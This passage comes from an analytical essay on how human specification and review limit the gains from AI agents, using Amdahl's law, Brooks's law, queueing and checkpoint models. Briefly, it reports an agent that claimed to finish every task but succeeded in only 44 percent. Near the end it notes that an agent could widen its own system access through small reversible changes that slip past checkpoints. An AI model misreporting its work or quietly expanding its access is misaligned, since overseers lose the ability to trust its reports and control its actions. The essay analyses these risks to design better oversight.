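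METR gives the example of an engineer who splits an 8-hour day equally between documents, which take one hour each, and code changes, which take five hours each. The engineer finishes 4 documents and 0.8 of a code change per day. AI then cuts a code change to one hour, so the same work takes 4.8 hours, a speedup of 67 percent. If the engineer still splits the day equally, they now finish 4 documents and 4 code changes. That work would take 24 hours without AI, so the speedup on the new tasks is 200 percent. If the engineer needs a balance of both, which METR models by taking value as the square root of documents times code changes, value rises by 124 percent.

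The gap between time saved and value gained can be much wider. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, use the name "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. One of the two began building personal apps once Claude could produce a working one from a single request. Each app would once have taken months, but he had built almost none before, which suggests that they were never worth months of work to him. For tasks like these, the time saved can overstate the gain in value by any factor.

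Survey answers fit this pattern, though they may not be reliable. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how AI had changed their work. The median reported gain was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording of the question. The sample was not random, and only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

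Work can be valuable even if there was little demand for it in the past. Some of Anthropic's engineers used Claude for work outside their skills. One built a complex interface and said they could not have done it alone. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) describes shipping things on an ordinary day that he would not have attempted a year earlier. But a firm could often have hired someone with the missing skill, and its choice not to is some evidence that the work wasn't worth the cost of hiring.

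How much this matters depends on how much human time the extra work takes. When one instruction covers thousands of edits, another thousand take almost no attention, so they are worth making even if each has little value. But if someone must read every piece, minor work takes up time the reviewer could use for important work. Suppose a dashboard would take 20 hours to build by hand and takes one hour of a person's time with agents. That is a speedup of 20, but if the dashboard saves its users only two hours in total, the firm gains one hour. It would gain more by using the reviewer's hour on a change that saves three hours.

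## Dividing review among many people

Ten people can check ten things at once, even though each person can check only one at a time. Osmani's lock belongs to a single developer, and a second developer who understands the system has a separate lock. The serial fraction should therefore include only the human work that has to happen in sequence, not all human time.

A firm can use extra people in two ways. The first is to give each person whole projects to specify and check. With unlimited agents, ten people can then accept ten of the 40-hour projects in the time one person accepts one. Throughput rises tenfold, but each project still takes 4 hours, so the speedup per project stays at 10. The second is to split the checking of one project among several reviewers to finish it sooner.

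### Splitting two hours of checking

With unlimited agents, the 40-hour project still takes 2 hours to specify and 2 hours to check. If m reviewers divide the checking evenly, the project takes 2 + 2/m hours. As m grows, the maximum speedup rises from 10 times toward 20 times, because specification still takes 2 hours.

Reviewers who split a project also have to compare notes. Suppose each pair needs 0.1 hours for this and only one pair talks at a time. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the project takes

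2 + 2/m + 0.1 × m(m − 1)/2 hours

The figure of 0.1 hours is invented for illustration. The last column of the table is calculated with the same figure, but with separate pairs talking at the same time.

| Reviewers | Speedup with no coordination | With one pair talking at a time | With pairs talking at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 15.0 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
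| 4 | 16.0 | 12.9 | 14.3 |
| 7 | 17.5 | 9.1 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 18.2 | 6.0 | 12.9 |

If only one pair can talk at a time, three reviewers finish soonest, and seven take longer than one because they form 21 pairs. If pairs can talk at the same time, four reviewers finish soonest, and even ten finish sooner than one. The effect of an extra reviewer on finishing time therefore depends on how the team coordinates as well as how much it has to discuss.

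### Brooks's law

The idea of counting pairs comes from Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Brooks wrote that people and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task without communicating, as in picking cotton. On a large software system, every new worker needs training, and if each part of the work has to fit with every other part, the number of pairs to coordinate grows roughly with the square of the number of workers. Brooks's law, which he called an outrageous oversimplification, is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

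Brooks illustrated it with three people who have four months to do 12 person-months of work. The first quarter of the work takes them two months, leaving 9 person-months of work and two months to do it. The manager adds two people, and one of the original three spends a month training them. At the end of that month, the five people have one month to do the remaining 7 person-months of work, so they will miss the deadline.

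By this arithmetic, the new people still help a little. Five people need 1.4 months for the remaining work, so they finish at 4.4 months, while the original three would have finished at 5. Brooks concluded that the project would be just as late as without the new people, but only because he also counted the work of redividing the job and the extra testing.

Reviewers who already know the system can divide ten unrelated changes among themselves with little need to coordinate. They need to coordinate more when reviewing ten parts of one new program, because they also have to check that the parts work together.

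Evidence from open-source software is mixed on how team size affects output per developer. According to *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019), Scholtes and colleagues studied 58 large projects with more than 30,000 developers and found that output per developer fell as teams grew. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) disputes their analysis and argues that output can grow faster than the team. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes work by Murić and colleagues on projects with fewer than 20 contributors, where output grew faster than the team, though the effect was weaker above ten people. These studies cover programming as a whole, so they are only indirect evidence about review.

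### The Universal Scalability Law

Neil Gunther, who studies computer performance, extended Amdahl's law to cover systems that get slower as they grow, and named the result the Universal Scalability Law. If C is the capacity of N workers relative to one, then

C = N / (1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

The σ term is contention, the time workers spend waiting for something that only one of them can use at a time. The κ term is coherency, the time they spend keeping their copies of shared information consistent. If κ is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law, with σ as the serial fraction. If κ is positive, capacity peaks at N = √((1 − σ)/κ) and then declines toward zero. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, compares the coherency term to Brooks's law, with people in place of processors.

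The formula fits the review example when pairs can talk at the same time. Half of the 4 human hours can't be split, so σ = 0.5. Each extra reviewer adds 0.1 hours, a fortieth of the total, so κ = 0.025. Capacity peaks at √(0.5/0.025), or about 4.5 reviewers. Four reviewers have a capacity of 1.43, which raises the speedup from 10 to 14.3, as in the table.

A programmer applies the same law to agents in the blog post *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower*. He runs four agents, each on a separate code repository, and estimates that 12 percent of the work is his planning and reviewing. He sets κ at 3.2 percent to account for the slowdown from switching his attention between agents. By his calculation, four agents do 2.29 times as much work as one, and eight would do only 2.20 times as much.

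The programmer calculated the drop at eight agents but did not observe it. Gunther, in *How to Quantify Scalability*, recommends fitting the formula to at least half a dozen measurements. But if the programmer's figures are about right, they are a good reason to divide the work. Two programmers with four agents each, on unrelated repositories, would do 4.6 times as much as one programmer with one agent. That is about twice what one programmer could do with all eight, because each switches among only four.

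### Liang's model of a team

Liang extends the single-person model to a team of n people who each have their own agents. If each of the E decisions takes c units of human effort, the elapsed time is

T = cE/n + βn + γτn

The first term is the human work, divided among the team. The second is the cost of keeping people's intentions consistent, where β is the cost per person. The third is the cost of combining everyone's output. It rises with τ, the amount each person produces with agents compared with working alone, and γ sets its size. The elapsed time is shortest when

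n = √(cE / (β + γτ))

Liang works out the best team size for a task of 5,000 decisions.

| Agents | Output per person (τ) | Human effort per decision (c) | Best team size | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 2 | 0.5 | 60 | 84 |
| Strong | 5 | 0.2 | 32 | 63 |
| Frontier | 10 | 0.1 | 18 | 55 |

Liang assumed all of the inputs, including β = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, rather than measuring them in a real team. Liang also set γ to zero for the team without agents, so combining people's work adds no overhead until they have agents.

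In this example, the best team shrinks mainly because there is less human work to divide. If γ were zero throughout, the best size would still fall from 100 to 32, because there is a tenth as much human work. The added work of coordination, which Liang emphasizes, lowers it further, from 32 to 18, because with agents each person produces more that the others have to integrate.

Liang predicts that firms will move toward small, autonomous teams, and expects five people with frontier agents to match 50 people without any. The formula is consistent with this, giving 107.5 units of time for the five and 125 for the 50. This is a good reason to avoid adding people to the same project to clear a review backlog, but not a reason to limit the number of small teams working on separate projects.

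### The supply of qualified reviewers

Dividing the checking among several people saves no human time, and coordination adds some. With three reviewers, the project finishes in just under 3 hours, but their three one-on-one conversations raise the total human time from 4 hours to 4.6. A firm with a fixed staff would complete 13 percent fewer projects with three reviewers on each than with one person handling each.

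A firm that wants to accept 100 such projects a week needs 200 hours of checking, which is full-time work for five people however it divides the task. If only two of its employees are qualified to check, it can accept 40 projects a week. A firm that divides review is therefore limited by the number of qualified reviewers it can find and afford.

Reviewers need the right expertise as well as free time. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes randomized trials at Meta, where software suggests reviewers for each code change. In a trial with 28,000 developers, half saw suggestions that favored people who had recently spent less time reviewing. A simulation on past reviews had predicted that the top suggested reviewer's workload would be 73 percent lower, but in the trial it was only 18 percent lower. Developers chose the top suggestion for 20 percent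 of changes instead of 30 percent, because they passed over people who had time but not the right expertise. Reviews did not get measurably faster, although Microsoft had reported gains of 14 to 21 percent from a similar system.

*Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) cites research by Porter and others in which reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects they found, and changes to the review process made almost no difference.

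Relying on the same few experts has its own drawback. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compares 516 reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one, all from Google's Chromium OS project. Reviewers who had done more reviews were less likely to catch the defect. The paper recommends balancing the load to avoid fatigue, though the busiest reviewers may also miss more because they get the hardest changes.

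The supply of reviewers could shrink. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that people learn to check work by doing routine work. If agents take over entry-level jobs, fewer people will become experts, just when firms need more of them. This prediction comes from an economic model, and the paper also suggests that practicing with AI could train people faster. A firm that stops hiring juniors may not notice the problem for years, because its current experts can still do the checking.

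### An experiment with one, two and four reviewers

*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) tested the effect of extra reviewers at Lucent Technologies, a telephone equipment maker. Over 18 months, developers building a compiler carried out 88 inspections of pieces of code about 300 lines long. The researchers randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each inspection team from a pool of 11 experienced developers. Some pieces had one team and others had two.

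Among the pieces reviewed by a single team, two reviewers found as many defects as four, and one reviewer found fewer. Larger teams used more working hours, but the time from the inspection request to the end of the review meeting was about ten working days regardless of team size.

Every reviewer in the experiment read the whole piece, so it tested repeating the same check. Splitting a check among reviewers might have different results. There was also little working time to save. At the median rate, inspecting a 300-line piece took under 7 person-hours, so most of the ten days was waiting. A firm that has four people read every change could reasonably try assigning two, so that the same staff can review twice as many changes. The evidence for this is thin because only 13 inspections had a single team of four and only 7 had a single reviewer.

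### Work that is hard to divide

Some checking concerns the whole project, such as whether the parts fit together. Suppose one agent changes a shop's software to store prices in cents, while another writes an invoice page that expects dollars. Two reviewers could each correctly approve one change, and the shop would still send invoices for a hundred times the right amount, so someone has to look at both changes together. If half an hour of the 2 hours of checking is of this kind, the ceiling on the speedup with any number of reviewers is 40/2.5, or 16, instead of 20.

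Good design can reduce the need for such checks. On OS/360, Brooks gave every programmer a copy of the project's documentation, which grew to more than 10,000 pages. The computer scientist David Parnas instead taught that programmers should build modules with clear interfaces and hide what is inside them. In *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years*, Brooks (1995) conceded that Parnas had been right, but warned that programmers will create bugs if they don't know exactly how the module on the other side of an interface behaves. A reviewer who knows only one module could miss those bugs for the same reason. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* found that reviewers were less likely to catch a defect when the change touched more directories.

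Reviewers have to handle conflicting changes one after another. If two agents edit the same function and one edit is accepted, someone has to revise the other and check it again. Osmani lists merge conflicts among the jobs that need the lock, and adding a second reviewer doesn't help if both are waiting for the same function. In the Lucent experiment, when a second team of two had to wait for the author to fix what the first team had found, the median inspection took 20 working days, twice as long as the others. Porter and colleagues stopped using that arrangement after four inspections.

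Some decisions, such as whether to release a product, also need one person to answer for them, but others can help prepare. Brooks favored Harlan Mills's proposal to organize programmers like a surgical team, with one person designing and writing the program while up to nine others test it, edit the documentation and build tools. With agents, one person would make the decision after others had run the tests and gathered the evidence. But if ten helpers each need three minutes to explain what they found, that person spends half an hour listening.

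Reviews can wait when no one person is responsible for them. Developers at Meta often assign a change to a whole team, so each member can assume that someone else will review it. In a trial with 12,500 developers, Rigby and colleagues had the software also name one person, chosen at random from the three best candidates. Changes spent 11.6 percent less time in review, though reviewers did not spend measurably less time reading them. Changes that already had a named reviewer did not slow down.

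## Reducing the human share with larger tasks and automated checks

In the 40-hour project, s is 0.1 because the person spends 2 hours specifying and 2 hours checking. Those hours depend on how the firm organizes the work. If one hour is enough for each, s falls to 0.05 and the maximum speedup doubles to 20, with the same agents and reviewer. Amdahl allowed for something similar in 1967, when he guessed that a special-purpose machine might halve the housekeeping.

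A firm can reduce human time by giving agents larger tasks, by having programs do some of the checking, or by writing instructions that cover many tasks at once.

### How much work to hand over between checks

Part of each check takes the same time regardless of how much the agent has done. The person has to stop other work, remember what they asked for and find the right files. If this takes c minutes per check and the agent takes k steps between checks, the fixed time averages c/k minutes per step, so it shrinks as tasks get larger.

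The person also has to read the work, which takes r minutes per step. If the stretch contains a mistake, they have to go back over it, which takes another d minutes for every step in the stretch. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mistake in k steps is 1 − p^k. Human time per step is therefore

c/k + r + d(1 − p^k)

Larger tasks reduce the time people lose to interruptions but increase the time they spend on repairs. Liang's reliability argument uses an acceptable risk of error to determine how often a person must check. With this formula, one can instead look for the interval between checks that takes the least human time.

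The table uses invented values of 10 minutes for c, half a minute for r and 2 minutes for d. The ceiling is based on an assumed 5 minutes per step for a person working alone. The middle columns give human minutes per 1,000 steps.

| Reliability per step | Best steps per check | Starting checks | Reading | Repair | Total | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | 714 | 500 | 1,025 | 2,239 | 2.2 |
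| 99% | 25 | 400 | 500 | 444 | 1,344 | 3.7 |
| 99.9% | 73 | 137 | 500 | 141 | 778 | 6.4 |
| 99.99% | 226 | 44 | 500 | 45 | 589 | 8.5 |

When the agent's reliability rises from 99 to 99.9 percent, errors fall tenfold and the person checks about a third as often. Human time falls only from 1.34 minutes per step to 0.78, because reading takes half a minute per step however good the agent is. Reading grows from 37 to 64 percent of human time, and even with a perfect agent the speedup could not exceed 5/0.5, or 10.

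When errors are rare, the best interval is close to √(c/(dq)), where q is the error rate, 1 − p. A tenfold drop in errors therefore makes the best interval about three times longer and cuts the time spent starting checks and making repairs to about a third. A rough estimate of the best interval is enough. At 99 percent reliability, checking every 15 steps or every 40 takes only 5 to 8 percent more human time than checking every 25.

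### The same problem in long computations

Engineers who run long computations on supercomputers face a similar choice. They periodically save the state of the computation, and after a crash they restart from the last saved copy. Saving too often wastes time, but so does redoing hours of lost work. Young proposed a rule for the best interval in 1974, and Daly later refined it to include recovery time, as *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) recounts. In its simplest form, the Young-Daly rule is

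T = √(2μC)

where T is the time between saves, μ is the average time between failures and C is the time one save takes. If a save takes 5 minutes and the machine fails every 1,000 minutes on average, engineers should save every 100 minutes. If it fails a tenth as often, they should save every 316 minutes.

*On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) explains the rule as a balance in which, at the best interval, the machine spends as much time saving as it expects to lose to failures. In the first example, each is 5 percent. For the same reason, the columns for starting checks and for repair are nearly equal in the lower rows of the table.

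The formula for agents has no 2 under the square root because agents' mistakes stay hidden for longer than crashes. A crash is obvious at once and loses half an interval of work on average, while an agent's mistake may go unnoticed until the next check, when the person has to go back over the whole interval. A bigger difference is that saving a computation doesn't require reading it. As failures become rarer, the supercomputer's wasted time shrinks toward zero, but a supervisor who reads everything still needs half a minute per step.

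Engineers can also save a computation's state just before a likely failure. In simulations, *Impact of fault prediction on checkpointing strategies* (2012) found that even a poor predictor of failures can shorten a computation considerably, and that predicting most failures matters far more than avoiding false alarms. The equivalent for an agent is to stop and ask when it is unsure. False alarms may matter more for agents, since each one interrupts a person.

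Both formulas assume constant error rates and overheads. *Dependency-Aware Rollback and Checkpoint-Restart for Distributed Task-Based Runtimes* (2017) describes systems that redo only the work a failure affected, and leaves open whether the Young-Daly rule is accurate for them. The same question applies to agents. If a mistake in one chapter of a report doesn't affect the others, repairs take less work and the best task size is larger than the formula gives.

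*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) shows that tasks can also be too large. In its experiment, 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes, sometimes with a single check at the end and sometimes with intermediate checks scheduled using a model of human time. Intermediate checks cut completion time by 14 percent, and 81 percent of participants preferred them. The paper gives the accuracy of agents at the time as 30 percent on ten-step tasks, or about 89 percent per step. With more reliable agents, the best interval between checks would be longer, and the advantage over one final check would probably be smaller.

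### When a person can stop reading

Assuming a constant reading time may be too pessimistic, since people can read less carefully as an agent improves. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models checking as a search in which looking longer makes finding a defect more likely. The person should keep looking only as long as the expected savings from finding a defect exceed the cost of the time.

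In Lijo's example, finding a defect takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and a defect that escapes takes up 600 minutes later. By Lijo's formula, a person should spend about 18 minutes checking a draft if 30 percent of drafts are defective, and about 6 minutes if 3 percent are. Each tenfold drop in the defect rate shortens the check by 11.5 minutes, as long as the rate stays above 0.85 percent. Below that rate, checking takes more time than it saves.

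A firm can't act on that threshold without knowing the error rate, and measuring it takes human time. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.85 percent of drafts are defective, someone would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no defects. At 6 minutes each, this would take 35 hours, and the firm may have to start over if it switches to a new model. This is practical for a company that produces thousands of similar reports a month, but not for one that builds a new product twice a year.

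### Checks that a program can run

Programs can replace some human reading. A test runs software and compares the result with the expected one. A schema describes the form data must take, so a program can reject an invoice with no date. A formal proof is a mathematical argument written so that a program can confirm each step.

If such checks let a person read only a tenth of the output, r falls from 0.5 minutes to 0.05. At 99.9 percent reliability, human time per 1,000 steps drops from 778 minutes to 328, and the ceiling rises from 6.4 to 15. Improving the agent alone could not have raised the ceiling above 10. The agent can also run the tests and fix failures before a person reviews the work, which raises p.

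An agent's announcement that it has finished is a poor substitute for checking the work externally. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reports on a model that submitted work in every trial but solved the problem in only 44 percent of them, according to an external check.

Some results can be checked just by running them. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate method for digital signatures, mostly without human intervention. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can check this attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the secret keys. Mythos Preview also found a faster attack on a reduced version of the AES cipher, but that result is harder to check. A formal proof can help, but an expert still has to make sure it proves the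 right theorem.

### What Lean checked and what people had to judge

Anthropic's results on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers, show how much work can remain after a program has checked every step of a proof. Anthropic published the results in four papers in November 2026. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) notes that the proofs were written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify mathematics.

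The most prominent result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems much faster than earlier methods if the lattices are large enough. Lean could confirm that the theorem follows from its assumptions. But it could not be used to determine whether ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US encryption and signature standards built on lattices, were still safe to use, which is what companies needed to know.

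Anthropic shared the results on November 16 with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, which published its judgment two weeks later. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), breaking the standards with the new algorithm would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far out of reach. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few. The algorithm's advantage grows with the size of each lattice component, but the two standards keep that size fixed and add more components for extra security.

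The panel advised organizations to keep adopting the standards, at the highest security level each application can support, but expected researchers to improve the attack soon. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, likewise recommended no immediate action and thought it would take weeks or months to work out the consequences for the standards.

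Lean did the part of the checking that grows with proof length. The rest depended on a few experts, who had to decide which questions mattered to users and how sure they could be of the answers. The panel had some help with these judgments from AI models, which it used to estimate the cost of the attack.

People also have to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless version in Lean is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

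The time a person needs to check the statement of a formal proof varies enormously. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) shows that the final statement of Anthropic's 13-million-line proof is only a few lines long, so a person can read it and leave the rest to Lean. Checking the statement takes much longer for a recent Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. That statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for its most irregular cases.

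Readers may also overestimate what a Lean file covers. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 of its mathematical results in October 2026. Xena found that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

### Specifying once and reusing the result

People can save specification time by reusing definitions from Mathlib, Lean's main library, when they state new theorems, because experts have already checked them. If Mathlib lacks a definition, someone has to write and check it. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, for example, needed over 10,000 lines on top of the library.

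Firms can do something similar with templates and standing rules. Suppose a firm spends 10 hours writing down its standards for a common kind of project, which cuts specification from 2 hours per project to half an hour. By the seventh project, the rules have saved more time than they took to write. Over 40 projects, specification takes 30 hours, including the time spent writing the rules, instead of 80. Human time then averages 2.75 hours per project, and the ceiling rises from 10 to 14.5. Checking still takes 2 hours per project and now accounts for most of the human time.

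Rules can also determine when an agent has to stop. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes a specification that sets limits within which routine work proceeds without review and fixed points where a person must give approval. For example, an agent could pay refunds of up to $50 without asking but need approval for larger ones. At other points, an agent can request help when it is uncertain, and the software coordinating the agents can call in a person if costs mount or something looks unusual.

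Reusable instructions may not stay useful for long. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor offer a basic set of prompts for turning mathematics papers of up to 150 pages into Lean, if the paper relies on little outside Mathlib. They had to design special workflows for this when they started in early 2026, but by November better AI had made those workflows largely unnecessary.

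A mistake in a shared specification also affects everything that relies on it. Symbolic Software (2026), which is in a public dispute with the developers of an ML-KEM implementation, reports that the developers' formal specification had described the wrong function since August 2024. Even a complete proof would only have shown that the program matched the incorrect specification. A firm that saves time by specifying once therefore has good reason to spend longer than usual checking the specification.

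### How much agents do between checks in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long it works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. The longest turns nearly doubled to over 45 minutes, then became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026.

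Minutes are an imperfect measure of task size, because a faster model finishes the same task sooner. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counts actions instead, such as editing a file or running a command. In about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, each prompt led to about 10 actions on average. The average was 12 in expert sessions and 5 in novice sessions.

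Short turns can make sense for someone watching the screen, who loses little time starting a check. If c is 1 minute instead of 10, the best interval at 99 percent reliability falls from 25 steps to 7. The 45-second median is therefore weak evidence about how much an agent could do alone. Anthropic thinks its models can handle more autonomy than users give them. Among its staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

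Keeping up with the reading seems to be the harder part. The average turn in the sessions produced 2,400 words, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Users who want to keep their own turns short have to skip most of it.

New users let Claude Code act without approval for each action in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Some of them may have replaced approving actions with watching the agent work, which can take as much time.

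These figures predate the models of late 2026. The study of 400,000 sessions also leaves out runs without a user present. Anthropic describes these runs as a substantial share of activity, and they probably include many of the largest tasks.

### AI checkers that make the same mistakes

A second AI could replace the human reviewer, even for work that no test or proof can cover. Catalini and colleagues warn that this can create false confidence. If the checker has the same blind spots as the agent, it will approve many of the errors it is meant to catch.

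Suppose an agent gets 1 percent of steps wrong, and a checker catches 95 percent of the errors that people plant to test it. If the checker catches the same share of the agent's own errors, 1 step in 2,000 stays wrong. If it misses 60 percent of them because it misreads instructions in the same way as the agent, 12 steps in 2,000 stay wrong. The test with planted errors shows a 95 percent catch rate in both cases, so a better test would use mistakes the agent has made in its own work.

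Catalini and colleagues assume a strong correlation in their model without measuring it. An AI checker can also be useful despite shared blind spots. When Asher compared the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with the published papers, one AI agent reported the differences, and a second agent's challenges to that report led to corrections.

Ordinary tests and proof checkers follow fixed rules, so they don't misread instructions. But when the agent writes the tests, they can repeat its own misreading. Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days after delivery, and an agent writing its returns program counts from the date of purchase instead. The agent will probably make the same mistake in the test, so the test will pass.

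A firm could choose a checker from a different developer, or have people write the most important tests. Outsiders can seldom tell whether firms do this. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public papers and documents about agent systems. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of what agents did, but only 4 clearly showed an independent check of the results. The systems may have had checks that the documents didn't mention.

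### More decisions before anyone looks

Checkpoints also limit how much an agent can decide before a person sees the result. At 99.9 percent reliability, the best task in the table is 73 steps long instead of 25. The chance that it contains a mistake is 7 percent instead of 22, but the agent makes about three times as many decisions before anyone looks. Task size and control were also linked in Anthropic's sessions, where Claude took about 8 actions per turn when the user made most of the decisions about how to do the work, and about 16 when Claude made most of the decisions about what to do.

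An agent told to repair a login page has few choices to make, but one told to modernize the whole login system may choose where to store passwords, which old accounts to delete and what outside software to rely on. The person who checks the finished system sees that it works and passes its tests, and may not notice that these choices were made. If they do notice an early choice, they have a reason to accept it, because undoing it would mean redoing much of the work. Larger tasks save time partly because a person no longer makes or reviews such choices along the way, as they would with narrow tasks.

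Catalini and colleagues argue that people don't need to understand how an agent works if they can verify what it produced. This is convincing for a mathematical proof, where the result contains everything that matters, but less so for the login system, because a demonstration of the finished product won't show which accounts are missing.

The formula for human time also assumes that people can repair any mistake in a fixed amount of time per step, which is false for a payment that has already gone out. Shi and DiFranzo would therefore concentrate checkpoints before important actions that are hard to reverse. This may take little time, since Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the agent actions it sampled were irreversible, which would mean stopping about once every 125 actions. But Claude made those estimates one action at a time, and a series of reversible actions can add up to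 something a person would have refused. An agent could widen its own access to a firm's systems through many small changes, each easy to undo, without reaching one of these checkpoints.

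## Whether a queue or a bottleneck describes the problem better

Human time can limit delegated work even if Amdahl's formula describes the limit wrongly. The formula doesn't account for agents starting the next job while a person checks the last one. Factory planners and telephone engineers have long had models for work that passes through one busy stage, and economists have a model for inputs that must be used together. These models and Amdahl's law all make different predictions about what happens when a firm adds another agent.

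### Overlapping work

Take a firm with a steady supply of projects like the 40-hour one. One person can specify and check a project every 4 hours, and N agents can execute one every 36/N hours. If the two kinds of work overlap perfectly, the slower one sets the pace. Compared with one person who does everything alone, the firm's throughput is

Throughput = the smaller of 1/s and N/(1 − s)

With nine agents, both terms equal 10. The agents spend 4 hours executing a project while the person checks the previous one and specifies the next. The firm accepts a project every 4 hours, although each one still takes 8 hours from start to acceptance.

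| Agents | Throughput when they take turns | Throughput when work overlaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 18 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| 36 | 8.0 | 10.0 |

If the person and the agents work at the same time, the maximum speedup is still 10, but the firm reaches it with nine agents. If they take turns, even thousands of agents only approach it. Working at the same time is at most twice as fast as taking turns, and the advantage is largest at nine agents, where the person and the agents need equal time.

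The central idea of the theory of constraints is that one stage, or a few, sets the throughput of the whole system, and speeding up any other stage only adds to the unfinished work. The physicist Eliyahu Goldratt set out the theory in 1984 in *The Goal*, a novel about a failing factory. Test Double's *AI tooling may have solved coding, but not solutions delivery* applies it to programming with AI.

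Amdahl's law leads to different advice, because in its formula every improvement helps a little. If a firm with four agents halves the human time per project, the formula's total falls from 13 hours to 11. With overlapping work, throughput doesn't change, because the four agents still need 9 hours to execute each project. That firm should add agents first, while a firm with 36 agents should cut human time.

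### Amdahl's law as the worst case of a queue

*A New Interpretation of Amdahl's Law and Geometric Scalability* derives Amdahl's formula from an old problem about a repairman who looks after several machines. Each machine runs for a time Z and then needs the repairman for a time D. Throughput is lowest if all the machines break down together and each waits as long as the last in line. In that case, the machines' total throughput divided by the throughput of a single machine equals Amdahl's speedup, with s = D/(D + Z).

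When each agent has its own 40-hour project, Z is 36 hours and D is 4. If nine agents all finish at once and none restarts until the person has dealt with all nine, the nine projects take 36 + 9 × 4 = 72 hours. That is 8 hours per project, five times as fast as a single agent. If the agents finish at different times, the person can deal with each one as it finishes, and nine projects can take as little as 40 hours.

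*Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008) argues that the worst case can't last, because the repairman releases the machines one by one and they break down at different times from then on. Gunther concludes that people can "defeat" Amdahl's law by letting requests come in at different times. That is too strong, since the person still has to spend 4 hours on every project, so the ceiling of 10 remains. But a firm can recreate the worst case by accident, for example by reviewing all its agents' work at one weekly meeting and letting none of them start again until the meeting ends.

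### Waiting for a reviewer

Perfect overlap requires work to arrive just when the reviewer is free. Agents finish at irregular times, and some checks take much longer than others, so items pile up at some hours, while at others the reviewer has nothing to do and can't recover that time later.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula from queueing theory for work that arrives at random:

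Average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m

Here ρ is the load, the share of the reviewer's time that arriving work needs, and m is the average time a review takes. The variability c² is the variance of review times divided by the square of their average. It is 0 if every review takes equally long, and 1 for the exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are long. The table gives the average hours from an item's arrival to its acceptance, including the review itself, which takes one hour on average.

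| Load | All reviews take one hour (c² = 0) | Exponential (c² = 1) | A few very long reviews (c² = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 80% | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 90% | 5.5 | 10 | 19 |
| 95% | 10.5 | 20 | 39 |

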